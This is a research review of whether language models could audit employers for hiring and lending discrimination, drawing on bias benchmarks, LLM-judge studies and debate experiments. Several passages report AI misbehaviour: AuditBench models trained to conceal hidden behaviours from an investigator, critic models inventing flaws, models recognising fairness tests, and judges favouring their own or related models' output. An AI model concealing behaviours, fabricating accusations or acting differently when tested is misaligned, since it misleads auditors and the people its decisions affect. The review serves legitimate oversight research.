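| Source of its aims | Pay, reputation, conviction | Training and instructions | Inference |
| Keeping to announced rules | Hard for outsiders to confirm | Outsiders can rerun the same version | Partly tested |
| Checks on the auditor | Occasional repeat audits, as in Gujarat | Thousands of trial cases on a copy | Tested, mostly on other tasks |
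| Reward for findings | Encourages false accusations, in theory | Probably does the same | Inference |

Most of the tests looked at language models that choose between applicants or judge short texts, so their results may not apply to a model that audits a company.

### Cheaper tests, and more of them

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe software that can test a language model for bias in hiring, lending and medical triage for less than $10. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method that lets an auditor ask fewer questions by choosing those that reveal the most about the gap between groups. Morla and colleagues report that it needs up to 40 times fewer questions than a standard sampling method.

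In the inspection game, half of deployers discriminated when an audit cost $2,000 and a finding was worth $4,000 to the auditor. That share is proportional to the cost of an audit, so a $20 audit would reduce it to 0.5%.

But anyone can query the models in these tests, while an employer's applicant records are private. Suppose an auditor must spend $1,900 on lawyers to get the records before running a $20 test. Each audit then costs $1,920, and 48% of employers would still discriminate. A language model therefore makes a large difference only if access to the records is cheap or guaranteed by law. This is an inference from the theory, because the studies measured the cost of testing and not how deployers respond to it.

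When tests are cheap, auditors can also easily keep testing until they find a difference between groups. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write everyday scenarios, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The model then played characters of different races, gender identities or political views, 20 for each group, and chose between two actions. The researchers kept a scenario if the groups' choices differed at the 5% significance level. Otherwise, the model could write a new one, up to three times.

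Alexander and colleagues collected 506 cases from 804 combinations of activity and trait. If no real differences existed, four attempts at a 5% threshold would produce a false finding for up to 19% of the combinations, or about 149 of them. False findings are therefore too few to explain all 506 cases, but the significance levels do not show which cases are false. The researchers acknowledge that they were searching for cases, not estimating how common bias is. An auditor that presented only its successes in court would hide the number of failed attempts, which the court would need to know. The researchers stopped adding cases when the cost of testing became impractical.

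### Where a model's aims come from

Tirole's supervisor could stay silent in exchange for a future job. A language model has no career, so a deployer has less to offer it. But the people who train and instruct the model decide what it looks for, and the deployer could try to influence them instead. A deployer that supplies its own auditor is much like a Gujarat factory that paid its own auditor. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to help developers reduce bias in the models they build. It could help a developer who wants a fair model, but it is not an adversarial auditor, because it works for the developer.

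Training can also leave a model with preferences that its makers may not have intended. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models as hiring managers. They wrote four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. The applications in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. Each model read one application at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview.

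The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, accepted White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones. This is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found at 108 large US employers. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Of the twelve other models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

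Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between model generations, but only one model represents the older generation. The gap may also be closing. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

An average gap can hide how often a name changes the answer. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points overall, but it gave the two applications in a pair different answers 15% of the time, often in favour of the White name.

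The researchers did not ask these models to audit anyone. But suppose an auditor uses one to decide whom a fair employer would have interviewed. An employer that interviews 50% of each group would seem biased against Black applicants in comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, and biased against White applicants in comparison with GPT-3.5-turbo. The auditor could therefore reverse its finding by switching models. The auditor can avoid this problem by hiding names from the model, or by calculating an impact ratio from the employer's own decisions without a model.

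The largest bias may concern age rather than race or sex. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. After post-training, the models chose applicants aged 45 to 58 between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points less often than those aged 22 to 35. In eight of the ten, post-training had shifted decisions against older applicants. An auditor that tested only what New York's Local Law 144 requires would miss this bias. An auditor built on one of these models might also fail to flag an employer's preference for younger applicants, though this is an inference.

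### How the test can shape the result

A language model that designs its own tests has to choose how to ask for a decision. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. In the simplest tests, the applications differed only in the applicant's name, and the models rated one applicant from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applicants. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal and did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they adjusted for the number of comparisons.

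The order of the list mattered about as much as the names. The applicant listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations in the rankings, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049. These estimates are too uncertain to show which effect is bigger, so the evidence is too weak to support the paper's title.

The models could also identify obvious tests. When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models tied them every time. When the researchers later asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But the models also tied the applications every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models were masking a racial preference. An auditor learns almost nothing from a test like this unless it also varies the applicants' qualifications, as the researchers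 did in a disguised version.

One apparent finding came from a mistake in the test. Applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 lower after the researchers reworded the instructions for some hiring cases, but Black names happened to be on weaker applications in those cases. The difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

The first version of *AgentFairBench* contained a false alarm of a different kind. Each profile came in six versions, one for every combination of three races and two sexes. Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of the same profile, which reflects the model's random variation. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average,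 than two random numbers are. If the variation follows a bell curve, the ratio would average 2.25 even if race and sex had no effect.

After fixing this, they analysed 7,909 decisions by four models, across 34 combinations of model, decision type and prompt. Four combinations, all in hiring, showed differences between groups that chance was unlikely to explain. White men scored lowest in all four, by less than 3 points out of 100. In one, the model selected 50.0% of White men and 64.6% of Black women, an impact ratio of 0.77, but the test used only 24 profiles.

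*AgentFairBench* obtains each decision from a single request and does not yet test agents that act in several steps. Some prompts include instructions to reason first, to imagine a discussion between an advocate and a sceptic, or to state whether the model needs more information, but the model never receives that information. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a small gap grows as a real screening system searches for, scores and then rejects applicants.

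Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found that the form of the question affects models' decisions. They gave four models 210 résumés and asked for decisions in six ways. The order in which two résumés were presented affected which one a model chose, and numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments. The models showed little or no bias based on names, including surnames associated with Indian castes.

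Recent models therefore seem to have small biases based on people's names, at least in these simple tests. An auditor looking for gaps this small can easily create or hide one through the order of a list or a poor statistical comparison.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Auditors can guard against such errors by choosing the test before they see the results, but outsiders have to be able to confirm that they kept to it. Morla and colleagues wrote down their plan in advance and then changed one rule after seeing a problem with it. The change reduced the number of significant combinations from six to four, and readers might never have known about it if the team had not disclosed it.

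Using a language model could make an audit easier to check, because the auditor can publish the model's instructions and version for an outsider to run again. The outsider may be able to repeat the audit exactly with a model that anyone can download, but this is harder with one that a company hosts. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini judged the same 200 responses twice, at a setting that should minimise randomness, and 6% of its stereotype labels changed.

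Publishing the whole test would let a deployer prepare for it. Morla and colleagues keep some of their profiles secret but publish a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody has swapped the profiles. An auditor could use the same method to commit to a random selection of employers, as recommended in the theory of inspection. But the auditor's owner could turn the model off once audits stopped finding anything.

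### How well models recognise bias

Researchers have also tested language models as judges of bias. In *AccessEval* (2025), models' scores for disability bias correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.86. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two models judging gender bias in stories matched the majority view of four people 69% to 86% of the time. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) found only moderate agreement on social bias, both among people and between people and a model. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as bias, which a more capable model would not settle.

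Agreement rates do not show whether a model used as a judge tends to flag too much or too little. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of error in a related task, detecting hate speech. The model caught 92% of the texts that people had labelled hateful, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 18% of the others. In a new sample of 900 texts, it wrongly flagged 58 and missed 19 hateful ones.

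A detection rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 18% would be good enough to deter discrimination in the inspection game. But because a language model costs little to run, auditors may be tempted to scan everything with it. If 50 of 1,000 texts were hateful, the model would correctly flag about 46 and wrongly flag about 170. Someone would have to review all the flagged texts before accusing anyone.

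Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested how typos affect four models' judgments of bias. Each model read 3,822 short answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and judged whether each answer pointed to one of the two people, which counted as biased, or to neither. The researchers then added typos to about 30% of the words and asked again. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

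| Judge | Neutral judgments that became biased | Biased judgments that became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 240 (11.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 112 (5.2%) | 20 (1.2%) |
| Gemma-4-12B (2026) | 31 (1.4%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 30 (1.6%) | 24 (1.3%) |

The experiment measures only whether judgments change, so it doesn't show whether the original judgments were right. Still, an auditor that used the weakest of these models to read recruiters' hurried notes might accuse many recruiters because of their spelling.

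In the earlier example, an audit caught 90% of discriminating deployers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If typos added false alarms at Llama's rate, the share wrongly flagged would rise to about 20%. At the lowest audit rate that deters discrimination, a complying deployer's expected fines would then rise from $1,250 to about $2,900. With GPT-5.4, they would rise much less.

### Rewarding a model for findings

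In theory, an auditor that earns a reward for every accusation will accuse everyone. A language model rewarded during training whenever it reported discrimination would probably behave similarly. The studies of bias judges did not test this, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which models that looked for flaws in other models' answers sometimes invented them.

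A developer could apply the earlier remedy, penalizing each wrong accusation, by training the model on a mix of hiring systems, some with planted discrimination and some without.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method on planted differences. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. A model trained on large planted gaps might similarly learn to find only obvious discrimination. It might also report discrimination too often if real discrimination were rarer than in training.

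### Copies of an auditor share its errors

Before relying on a model, a regulator can test a copy of it on thousands of planted cases to estimate its detection and false-alarm rates. It could hardly ask a human consultant to work through that many. But copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so having a hundred copies read the same file adds little. Even using different models helps less than one might expect.

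*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. A model's error was the difference between its rating and a person's, and these errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical pairs of models from different companies.

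Suppose one auditor misses 20% of the deployers that discriminate. If a second auditor also misses 20%, independently of the first, only 4% will go undetected. But if the second misses 60% of the deployers that the first missed, 12% will go undetected.

Auditors who use language models may be most likely to miss errors when their model is related to the deployer's. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

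Models may also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose résumés were written by the same model that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with résumés written by people. One inference is that an auditor might overrate an employer's justification for a hiring test if the employer used the auditor's model to write it. Simple changes, such as telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, considerably reduced the hiring bias.

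Shared preferences also harm applicants in a way that an auditor can detect only by comparing decisions across employers. Bone and colleagues counted applicants as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them over a rival less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more about which qualifications were best. Among post-trained models, the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

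### Two models arguing before a judge

A court or regulator could have a second model argue against the first rather than give its own verdict. Researchers call this debate. It resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's system of opposed advocates, except that the advocates are models.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. In the main experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of people who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one claim, which could be true or false, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

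About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic by design, so people who already know something might gain less. The paper also reports the benefit carried over to related claims, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

Debate was less reliable when the judge was a model weaker than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%. In the same study, model judges with human-like profiles were more accurate than people (78.5% vs. 70.1%). The evidence does not clearly favour either people or models as judges.

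Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. They asked weaker models to judge stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right answers about as often as it did without the critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

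A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable benefit. But in Krishna and Morgan's theory, a longer debate can bring out more of the truth. The results may differ because a judge can check code or a logic puzzle directly, while the listener in their theory cannot check what the experts say.

This suggests that an auditor should make claims the judge can test. A judge with access to the software could test the earlier claim about employment gaps by running the software without that rule. A claim that a recruiter's notes sound prejudiced is harder to check, so debate may help less. None of these experiments concerned discrimination, and the debaters had nothing at stake outside them.

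### A deployer with something to lose

No published study appears to test a language model auditor against a deployer with a stake in the result. In the closest test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and not to admit it. An investigator model then questioned each one and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time when the investigator could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the most useful extra tool.

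The hidden behaviours did not include discrimination in hiring or lending, and no company stood to lose money if the investigator guessed correctly. The investigator also faced no penalty for wrong guesses, so the success rates are little help in estimating how often it would raise false alarms. False alarms matter because a court would soon stop trusting an auditor that accused an employer of ten things in the hope that one was true.

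*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers people with a stake in the result. Several auditors measure the fairness of a language model and share their results, but one of them is working with the model's provider and sends false figures to make the model look fair. The paper proposes a method for combining results that should let the honest auditors reach the right conclusion despite the false figures. It does not address whether the provider then changes the model.

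To test whether a model auditor can constrain a deployer, an experiment would have to let the deployer gain from discriminating and penalize it for what the auditor finds. It would also have to track how many people from the disadvantaged group the deployer selected, not only the impact ratio.
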